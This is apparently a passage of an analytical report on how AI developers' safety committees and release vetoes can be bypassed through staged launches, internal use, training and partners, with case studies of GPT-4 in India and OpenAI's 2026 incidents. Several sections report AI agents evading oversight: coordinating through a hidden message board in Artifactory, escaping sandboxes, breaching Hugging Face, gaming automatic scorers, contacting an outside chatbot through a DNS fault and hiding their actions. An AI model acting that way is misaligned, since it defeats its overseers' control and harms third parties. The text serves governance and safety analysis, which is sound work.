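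A company's own safety committee differs in that its authority need not stop at a border. If its rules require review only before a launch in the United States or Europe, management can first run a "pilot" in a smaller market, then bring the committee a product with satisfied customers and a clean record. A company can also start a test abroad before a required review is finished, as reportedly happened with an early version of GPT-4 in India (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #16*).

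Comparing the safeguards in the early and late launch countries helps show whether a staged release is a safety practice or an evasion. If the safeguards are the same and only documents or translations are missing, the order of launch is mostly an administrative matter. If the safeguards themselves are unfinished, the company is testing the model on people whose governments demand less.

Regional release also limits some harms better than others. Bad medical advice in a local language mostly affects people where the model is available, but an attacker can use a model launched in one country to write malicious software and attack computers in any other. Launching a model with Astra's abilities in a small country first therefore doesn't keep the risk small.

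Mythos also reached some regions before others, but weak regulation does not explain the order. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes press reports that the second group of partners included organisations in Australia, Japan, France, Germany and other countries friendly to the United States. Several of these countries belong to the European Union, whose AI law is among the strictest in the world.

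### What a quiet first stage proves

Management will often argue for a wider release on the ground that nothing went wrong in the first stage. How much this is worth depends on the number of users. Suppose each user has the same probability p of being involved in a serious incident, and that incidents are independent of one another. The probability that n users produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet stage, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

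(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives a 95% upper bound on the incident rate.

| Users in the first stage, with no incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | The same rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 people |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 people |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 people |
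| 30 million | 0.00001% | 10 people |

These figures are upper bounds, and the true number may be zero. But a stage of 1,000 users with no incidents is weak evidence of safety. A model that would harm 200,000 people in an audience of 100 million has about a one-in-seven chance of passing such a stage without an incident. Lowering the bound to 10 people would take 30 million users without an incident, and by then the developer has more or less launched the model.

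The calculation also assumes that the company notices every incident. If it notices only half, the bound doubles, and 1,000 users with no detected incidents are compatible with 600,000 people harmed. The calculation further assumes that the model and its safeguards stay the same between stages and that each user's exposure is similar. A two-week first stage provides little evidence about harm that builds up over a year of use.

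The early users must also resemble the later ones, and in a restricted release they usually don't. Even if none of the roughly 50 initial Mythos partners had caused an incident, the upper bound on the share of organisations that would cause one would still be about 6%. Anthropic also chose these partners because it trusted them, so their good conduct is almost no evidence of what criminals would do with the model.

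Deliberate misuse breaks the assumptions more thoroughly because attackers share methods. Within days, a thousand people can be using a jailbreak that one person found, so the incidents are not independent. For the gravest harms, such as an attack on a power grid, one case in 100 million users may be too many, and no first stage of practical size can rule out a risk that small. Evidence about this kind of risk has to come mainly from skilled testers who deliberately try to misuse the model.

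When a model's weights are published, a staged release gives the developer almost no evidence for deciding whether to widen access. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model privately, where the developer cannot see what happens, so an absence of reports means very little. If the first stage does produce a bad result, the developer can no longer withdraw the weights.

Laboratory tests can also miss rare failures. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early Mythos versions covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. Even at a rate of exactly one in a million, a test of 10,000 sessions would miss the behaviour 99 times out of 100. OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card six days after launch, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

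### How to tell staging from evasion

Five tests separate a trial from a launch that merely proceeds slowly.

The committee should approve the first stage, however small, because otherwise it can't control when the release begins. It should also fix the exit criteria, the conditions for moving to a larger group, before any results come in. A criterion might be no serious incident among 100,000 users in 30 days, with monitoring that catches at least 90% of the test cases the company plants. If the criteria aren't fixed in advance, management can call any results good enough.

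Each expansion of the user group needs a new decision, and without one the group stays the same size. The company has to monitor use well enough to notice an incident. It should also test withdrawal by cutting off some users and timing how long this takes, since an untested plan may not work under pressure.

| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A body other than management approved the first stage | Anthropic's announcements name none | OpenAI's launch posts name none |
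| Exit criteria fixed beforehand | Partly: "highly robust" safeguards before general access, with no measure of robustness | A timetable of days, with no condition stated in the launch posts |
| Fresh decision at each enlargement | Yes, in June, by Anthropic after consulting others | Not described in the launch posts |
| Monitoring | Classifiers watched for misuse without blocking it | Monitors could stop unauthorised actions |
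| Tested withdrawal | Not described in the announcements | Not described in the launch posts |

Mythos comes closer to a real trial because its stages were small and about two months apart, and Anthropic said what was preventing a general release. However, a small group of outsiders reportedly gained unauthorized access to the model on the day of the announcement (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

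The greater weakness is that Anthropic both set the condition for general access and judged whether it had met it. In June the necessary safeguards did not exist. By early September the company was selling Claude Fable, a line of models developed to offer Mythos-level capabilities more broadly, with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. Anthropic may well have solved the problem by then. But it had never defined "highly robust" numerically, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards improved enough or Anthropic lowered its standard.

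Astra had stronger controls on use than Mythos Preview, but its first release stage was too short for OpenAI to learn much about the model. That stage resembled a head start for selected customers more than an experiment. The separate, slower release of Astra's cybersecurity functions is better described as staging.

The Astra launch was not necessarily an evasion. OpenAI had held the model back for weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and the Safety and Security Committee may have reviewed the whole plan. If the committee approved access for all paying users at the outset, knowing that access would be limited for the first few days only for technical reasons, it had no need to decide again. If it approved access only for the Daybreak organisations, or was never asked, the same timetable would have bypassed it.

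Developers can work with an outside body that controls the first group of users. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, Roytburg and Nolan reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The government's stated concern was security, but political approval of individual customers has its own dangers. A safety committee could avoid most of these dangers by approving the size and type of each group and letting the company choose the customers.

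## Internal use and further training of a model not cleared for release

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model, and they can keep using it even if a safety committee vetoes its release, because the veto covers only release. Engineers can have the model write code, researchers can run it as an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools), and the company can use its output to train the next model. The company can also keep training the vetoed model itself.

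This internal work now shapes later models. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. If a model that the committee refused to release helps build its successor, it can plant faults in a model that the committee later approves. It might hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards an unproductive approach, and they would struggle to notice because nobody yet knows the right answer.

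Restricting a model to internal use also doesn't fully contain it. OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of an OpenAI post. Researchers often work with versions that lack the public product's safeguards, and an employee could misuse these versions or an intruder could steal them.

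### The July breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved, which it calls Internal Model 1. A veto that takes effect only at release would therefore never have applied to that model.

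OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. It ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no permission to use the internet or talk to one another. But they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and they discovered they could also leave messages there.

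In May, agents in training runs used Artifactory as a message board, leaving notes there for one another, Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*. By the end of that month, some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI's staff noticed in May and closed off the access, but the agents kept finding other ways out. In early July their heavy use of Artifactory caused an outage, and OpenAI rebuilt the service. The managers handling the outage didn't know about the message board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*. On 8 July the agents started a new board by writing messages into directory names.

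METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what followed. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, carried out the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. They shared stolen credentials and divided large problems into smaller jobs. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

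The agents didn't set out to attack Hugging Face. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so they tried to fool the automatic scoring system or find solutions elsewhere. Some agents objected on ethical grounds, but others carried on in their place.

METR's evidence is strongest for the attack itself. The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, limited it to one week of a two-month episode and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. METR used AI models to help analyse the records, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that these models often believed the rogue agents' reasoning. The account of May and June depends mostly on OpenAI's own report, which covers the whole period in less depth.

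OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the same incident, so the replay was an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

### A deliberate detour or a gap nobody chose

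Management can deliberately get around a veto on release by using the model internally. It does this when it expects a refusal, or has already received one, and wants the model's benefits anyway. It might give thousands of contractors access to the model and call them all internal users. The gap can also be unintentional, if the people who wrote the veto never considered internal use.

The July breach looks like a gap, since there is no sign that anyone kept Internal Model 1 inside the company to avoid the SSC. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

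Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster".

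Pachocki's explanation and the emails can both be accurate, because executives who underestimate a model will also tend to dismiss warnings about it. But once they have been warned, they are choosing to leave the gap open. That choice does not bypass a veto, but it has the same effect. A committee that received such warnings directly could have asked for monitoring before the tests went ahead.

Other developers have the same gap. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) examined agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escaping sandboxes and trying to hide what they had done.

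### The September training run

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was still training found a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the fault to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later (NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*). In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). By that standard,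 staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

A committee of part-time directors can't respond to an alert in half an hour. To control training, it has to set conditions before a run starts, such as a tested automatic stop, and leave emergency decisions to staff.

### What withholding GPT-6.1 Astra stopped

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public that month. News coverage called this a cancellation over deceptive behaviour, as in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In its November post on managing frontier risk, OpenAI gave the model as an example of those it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards". This wording suggests a postponement and leaves room to train the model further and release it later.

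The difference matters because developers usually build a model in two steps. They first train a base model on a very large body of data, then shape its behaviour with further training. If the deception came from the second step, it makes sense to keep the base model and repeat that step differently. A refusal to release the finished model doesn't oblige a company to delete the base model or stop staff from using either model.

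A successor built on the same base as a refused model could reach the committee under a new name and with better test results. The retraining may have removed the fault, or the model may have learned to hide it. OpenAI's guidelines on training recommend that the automatic graders that reward a model should not see its step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning can learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. A committee that has refused one model needs to know which later models share that model's base or learned from its output. Otherwise it can't ask whether the original fault is still there.

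### OpenAI's new reviews

In response to the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. After the September incident, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These pauses stopped activity that a release veto would not cover, but they lasted only as long as management wanted.

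OpenAI then began turning its practice into rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it didn't claim to meet that standard yet. Its guidelines also recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

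In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can enforce some limits on the internal use of models. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that the job still has permission before producing any output. Any job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case (Raj 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Staff or monitoring systems can cut off a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI also checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Much depends on who approves the safety cases, and Raj doesn't say who does.

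The broadest change, which OpenAI described on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. As described, this closes much of the gap, because a model now needs a review before staff can use it widely.

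It is less clear that the SSC can stop a model at these points. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed with" the internal Safety Advisory Group and "overseen by" the SSC. The word "may" applies to both, so neither step appears to be compulsory. A team could move a model into internal deployment days before the SSC heard about it without breaking the rule as worded. The review would amount to a veto only if management referred the decision to the SSC and held the model back until the SSC answered.

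The SSC may still have the power to intervene, since its oversight under the 2025 memorandum extends to model development. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and it doesn't mention halting a training run or internal use. OpenAI's internal procedures may also be stricter than a summary in a blog post would show.

### The cost of reviewing internal use

Researchers object that they can't study a model without running it, and that a committee review of every use would halt research, including safety research. ExploitGym was itself a test of dangerous abilities. The stricter controls OpenAI introduced after July caused significant costs and delays, and monitored work needed about 20% more computing power. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, evidently because the restrictions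 had interrupted that work too.

The arithmetic supports the objection. If a developer starts 2,000 research jobs a week and a committee spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 500 hours a week, far more than a few part-time directors have. But if the committee approves the conditions for routine work in advance, and only 1% of jobs fall outside them, it has 20 jobs a week to review, which takes five hours.

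This is the argument for tiered thresholds, under which the amount of review depends on what the model can do and what it can access. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already has such tiers, although the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. The April 2025 version treats internal use differently in each risk area.

| Area | Required at "High" capability | Required at "Critical" capability |
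|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

Self-improvement, the last row in the table of safeguards, has the weakest protection, although it is the category where internal use matters most. A model reaches "High" in this category when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such a model could do much of the work on its successor, yet the table requires only security controls for it.

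Tiered approval need not stop ordinary experiments. A committee could let staff approve small, isolated tests but make the decisions on wide use by employees, work on a successor, and any continued use of a model it has refused to release. OpenAI has shown that a partial stop is practical. Earlier in 2026, it withdrew an experimental model from internal use after the model posted to public GitHub pages despite instructions to use only Slack. OpenAI resumed limited internal use after fixing the weaknesses, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*.

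The tiers would have to count related jobs together. Each of the 1,200 agents in July was supposed to work alone on its own task, so a limit on the size of a single job would have missed them. Tiers also depend on a correct estimate of what a model can do, and OpenAI's estimate for Internal Model 1 was wrong. It is safer to put every new model in the strictest tier by default until tests justify a lower one, although this slows the early experiments from which researchers learn the most.

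## Release through partners, licensees and affiliates

A developer can control what its own staff do with a model, but large developers usually also license their models to other companies, run them on other companies' computers and lend them to outside testers. A safety veto binds only the companies and people it names. If a partner it doesn't name releases the model to the public, users face much the same risks as if the developer had launched it, but the committee that holds the veto has no authority to stop the release.

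### What passes to the partner

The developer's control depends mostly on who holds the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own servers and sells only access to it can close a customer's account within minutes. Once a partner has a usable copy of the weights, the developer has to either ask the partner to stop using them or sue.

| Channel | What passes | Who can still stop a release | When the developer's committee loses control |
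|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's servers | Answers only | The developer | Seldom, except over answers already delivered |
| Hosting by a cloud company | Weights, on the host's machines | The developer and the host | When the host can start the model alone |
| Licence that includes the weights | Weights, often with code | The licensee | On delivery, or at signature if the licence covers future models |
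| Joint venture | A licence, money and staff | The venture's board | When the developer accepts less than a blocking vote |
| Sale of the model or the business | Everything sold | The buyer | When the sale closes |
| Transfer of staff | Knowledge of how to build the model | The new employer | When the staff leave |

Hosting is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because it depends on technical details such as who holds the administrator passwords. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service and also builds them into its own products, as Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) explains. Lokmat Times, citing a Wall Street Journal report from the same period, adds that a few Microsoft teams had access to the models' code and weights, though most of the company did not. Those teams could probably have run a model without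 OpenAI's help.

When a developer licenses one finished model, its safety committee can examine the model and object before the handover. If the developer instead licenses every model it will build over the next several years, the time to object is before the contract is signed, when the later models don't exist and can't be tested. Unless the contract lets the developer withhold a particular model, the developer would have to breach it to act on an objection the committee raises in the fourth year.

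In a joint venture, a developer and a foreign telecoms company might each own half of a new business that runs the model abroad, so neither controls it. The committee can ask the developer's representatives on the venture's board to vote against a launch, but a tied vote may not stop it, and those representatives may owe duties to the venture itself. Selling the model is a simpler way around the committee, which remains with the seller. A developer that buys a start-up may also acquire models that already have users and that its committee has never reviewed.

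A project can move beyond a safety committee's authority without a sale if its staff join another company. Local News Matters reports that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, almost all the employees signed a letter urging his return, after Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Microsoft already had a licence, and a few of its teams had the weights. With the staff as well, it could have continued much of OpenAI's work under its own management, while OpenAI's board kept its authority over a company with few employees. The offer was a response to a leadership crisis, and there is no sign that anyone intended it to avoid safety review. Four months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, and licensed its models without buying its shares.

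### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In the best-known case of a partner releasing a model without the required review, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. The joint Deployment Safety Board had not approved the model. US Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan described the episode in a letter to Altman and asked him to list every time an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

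The fullest account of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India comes from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which The New Yorker published in April 2026. According to a summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI had advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and users did not know which model they were using.

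OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee stopped Tasha McCauley as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that Altman did not tell the board. Neither that summary nor Madhyamam Online includes a response from Altman on this point.

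Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted Microsoft's denial and said this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article. Microsoft then reversed its position. Madhyamam Online dates the reversal to after the New Yorker article of April 2026, but this must be a mistake, because Warren and Trahan were already writing about it in August 2024.

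The accounts also differ on which model the Indian users used. The senator's letter and the summary of Hagey's book name GPT-4, while the passage from The New Yorker refers to "an early version of ChatGPT". Early in 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson told Futurism that "Sydney", the chatbot's code name, was an old name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that the company had begun testing more than a year before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so those tests must have begun with a different model.

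These statements are compatible if Sydney was a product whose underlying model changed, with an early GPT-4 added in the second half of 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found evidence of a November 2022 public test in India, and user complaints about the chatbot's behaviour. The date is consistent with GPT-4, but the complaints don't identify the model.

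It is also unclear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam Online writes that OpenAI's leadership was not told at the time, and also that Altman left the test out of his briefing. If the first statement is true, Altman may not have known about the test when he gave the briefing. But someone at OpenAI advised against the plan, and so must have known about it.

The India test is separate from the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, though both involved the DSB. The Turbo dispute arose inside OpenAI in 2023. Murati testified that Altman had misreported legal advice in that dispute, but by her account the review went ahead. Local News Matters reports that Toner and McCauley discussed the Turbo dispute at trial, so their testimony doesn't corroborate the account of the India test.

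### A review that bound Microsoft on paper

In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the DSB's processes in 2021. Agreed capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and the two companies had used the process for several models, including GPT-4. The rule therefore covered Microsoft as well as downstream launches.

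Microsoft's staff may have thought a limited test was not a deployment, or the team running the test may never have heard of the DSB. The second explanation is less plausible if OpenAI had advised against the test, unless the advice never reached that team. In either case, OpenAI had no practical way to prevent the test, because Microsoft already had the model and could switch it on by itself. A partner's signed agreement provides much less protection in that situation.

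Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety policy at OpenAI, thinks the precedent mattered more than the danger of that particular model. This seems right, because an early GPT-4 in a search engine could mislead or insult people but do little of the damage that a current model with strong hacking skills could. Mowshowitz thinks the test had lasting effects, because text about Sydney entered the training data of later models. But much of that text must have come from the public launch in February 2023, which was far more widely reported.

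Business Standard, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft before that launch about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. Microsoft launched anyway, and after a run of inaccurate and strange answers it limited the length of conversations, at first to five turns. The DSB may have approved the launch by then while OpenAI's staff still thought it premature, but a warning from a partner's employees is not binding, even when it is well founded.

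The two companies were also competing. OpenAI had given Microsoft only a few weeks' notice of ChatGPT, and some Microsoft employees feared that it would draw attention away from the new Bing. When two partners can each launch a product built on related models, a launch by one pressures the other to follow. A committee that can stop only one of them will face the argument that its caution just gives the market to the other.

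### How far "controlled affiliates" reaches

The 2025 memorandum extends the SSC's oversight to the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates". American securities rules define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through shares, contracts or other means. The memorandum need not follow that definition, but the definition is close to the ordinary meaning of control. If the ordinary meaning applies, OpenAI could not remove a subsidiary from the committee's oversight by renaming it or moving it to another country.

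An independent licensee probably isn't covered, because a licence may restrict what the licensee does with one model but doesn't let the developer choose the licensee's executives or set its strategy. Microsoft, for example, received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's for-profit company in the 2025 restructuring, but OpenAI has no comparable power over Microsoft.

The SSC still has some say. OpenAI Group is a controlled affiliate, and it is the one handing the model to a licensee, so the committee could treat the handover as the step that needs approval. How much this would help depends on what OpenAI has already promised.

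Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. These rights include models that OpenAI builds after reaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people at most economically valuable work), "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't define the guardrails or name anyone to judge whether they are appropriate.

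Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI arrives, the resulting models are subject to limits on computing power. These limits, which the companies described as far larger than the systems then in use, involve no safety review.

Under the published terms, Microsoft could take a model that the SSC had refused to release, train it further and put it in its own product. The SSC could object if OpenAI had not yet delivered the model. After delivery, the SSC would have to rely on Microsoft's goodwill or on unpublished contract terms, which may include a duty to wait for OpenAI's approval of each model.

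### Contractors and outside testers

Developers often give contractors access to models before release so that the contractors can look for dangerous abilities. A committee that wants independent evidence needs this testing, so people outside the company must get access to the model before the committee has approved it. Contractors may also receive versions with weaker safeguards.

In 2026, models from Meta, Google and Anthropic entered outside computer systems during evaluations, some of them run by the security firm Irregular. When a contractor runs an evaluation, it shares responsibility with the developer. The contractor may build the sandbox while the developer supplies the model, and each may assume that the other is watching the network connection. If an agent escapes the sandbox, the developer may not see the activity and the contractor may not recognise it.

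A lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX presents such incidents as an industry-wide pattern. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, alleges that developers were investigating dozens, and eventually thousands, of autonomous attacks and similar events. Its examples include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The press reports it cites link the first to OpenAI's agents and the second to an Anthropic model. No court has tested these allegations, and neither example shows that a contractor was at fault.

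The contractor cases are evidence that developers lost control of their models, but not that anyone was trying to evade a veto. A company that wanted to evade one would gain little from an evaluation in which a model broke into a third party's computers, leading to a public apology. Evasion would look more like a developer sending a vetoed model to a "testing partner" that then used it for months for ordinary commercial work.

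In either case, a committee can address the problem by approving the conditions of a model's loan in advance, such as a sandbox that the developer has inspected, a named person who can shut it down and a date for returning or deleting the model. These conditions can hinder outside testing. Small research groups may be unable to afford secure facilities, and a developer that dislikes criticism could use strict conditions to keep its harshest testers away.

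### Why a partner might refuse

A partner has legitimate reasons for not wanting another company's committee to control its products. Large partners already review their own products. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", which could affect physical safety or human rights, for example, and the office restricts some other uses outright. A partner's review can also catch problems that the developer's misses. Microsoft's paper on the new Bing (2023) defined a response as "grounded" if the search results or other input sources supported its statements. This is a sensible test for a search engine, but a committee worried about cyberattacks would be unlikely to apply it.

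The weakness of this argument is that the partner's reviewers work for the partner. Microsoft had rules for responsible AI when it ran the India test. Semafor pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft had not at first disclosed the test, although transparency was one of its stated principles. A second review helps if each reviewer can stop the launch, but a partner's review is a poor substitute for a veto the partner has ignored.

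Partners also need to know that a model will stay available. A hospital group that has built its appointment system on a licensed model can't replace it overnight because a committee of four directors has become worried about safety. Anthropic's customers abruptly lost access to Mythos 5 after a government directive. Buyers will ask for a lower price or a guaranteed notice period, or choose a developer that has no such committee.

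Foreign partners such as public authorities and regulated banks also object that they answer to their own governments and may be unable to let a private committee abroad block a service they are legally required to provide. Some governments would regard such a veto as a political risk, whatever the committee's intentions.

A veto over a partner's release could also be used to limit competition. OpenAI sold ChatGPT while Microsoft sold a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, so a veto over Microsoft's launch could have protected OpenAI's product as well as the public. Partners would have less reason to fear this if the committee had to give written safety reasons and apply the same standard to the developer's own products. It could then block a model from Bing while allowing it in ChatGPT only if it could point to a real difference in safeguards or users.

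### Contracts, suspension rights and release keys

A flow-down clause is the easiest way to extend a veto to partners. The licensee promises not to release a model until the developer's committee has approved it, and to put the same condition in its contracts with its own customers. If a company breaches the clause, the developer can ask a court for an order or for damages, but it has to find out about the breach first, and it can sue only the companies that signed. If a licensee leaves the condition out of a contract, the customer under that contract and any companies it supplies are not bound by it.

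A suspension right lets the developer cut off a partner's access when the committee tells it to. This works well if the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can act without the partner's help. If the partner has the weights, the developer can only demand that the partner stop using them, and sue if it refuses. Most partners will also insist on notice. If a product gains 200,000 users a day and the contract requires 30 days' notice, six million more people will start using the model during the notice period.

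A release key is meant to enforce the restriction through hardware. The developer encrypts the weights before delivering them, and the partner runs them on chips with a protected area. The chips can prove to a remote computer which software they are running. If the proof matches an approved version of the model, the developer's key server sends a temporary key. If the key expires without renewal, the model stops. This default is fail-closed, because the partner gets no new key while the committee is undecided.

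A shorter key lifetime is safer but makes service less reliable. In the same example, a key that lasts a week would let in at most 1.4 million new users after the committee's decision, and one that lasts an hour about 8,300. But a key server that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. With hourly keys, any outage longer than an hour would shut down the partner's product. With weekly keys, most outages would have no effect on the product if the partner renewed a day early.

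| Measure | Effect on an unwilling partner that holds the weights | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-down clause | A court order or damages, usually after the release | Discovering the breach, and an unbroken chain of contracts | Negotiation and audits |
| Suspension right | Little, unless the developer also runs the servers | The length of the notice period | Sudden loss of service for customers |
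| Release key | The model stops when the key expires | Secure chips, and no unencrypted copy | Outages and slower technical work |

Release keys can't stop a partner that already has an unencrypted copy of the model, as Microsoft's teams may have had in 2022. A partner that owns the hardware has time and opportunity to attack it. A key can also confirm which model is running but not who is using it, so a partner with approval for an internal coding tool could connect the same model to a public website. Only a contract with inspection rights addresses this last problem.

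Who controls the key server matters as much as the encryption. If management runs the server, it can issue a key for a model the committee has refused or never seen, so the key protects the developer from its partner but doesn't enforce the committee's veto. To enforce the veto, the server would have to require a second approval from someone who answers to the committee.

For new partners, the safest arrangement is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and combine a flow-down clause with a suspension right. Keys are worth the trouble when a partner must hold the weights, for example because a government won't let its data leave the country. Existing licences are harder to fix. OpenAI may not be free to add a key or a committee's approval to models it has already promised Microsoft, and Microsoft would presumably want something in return.

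## Control over what the committee sees, when it sees it and what it may decide

A committee can hold its own release key and still approve the wrong launch, because management usually influences its information, timing and agenda. Management writes the committee's papers and can shape what staff test, how they summarise the results and what they leave out. It also helps to schedule meetings, so it can affect when the papers arrive and whether a launch falls between meetings. Finally, it draws up the options on which the committee votes.

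### The three GPT-4 features

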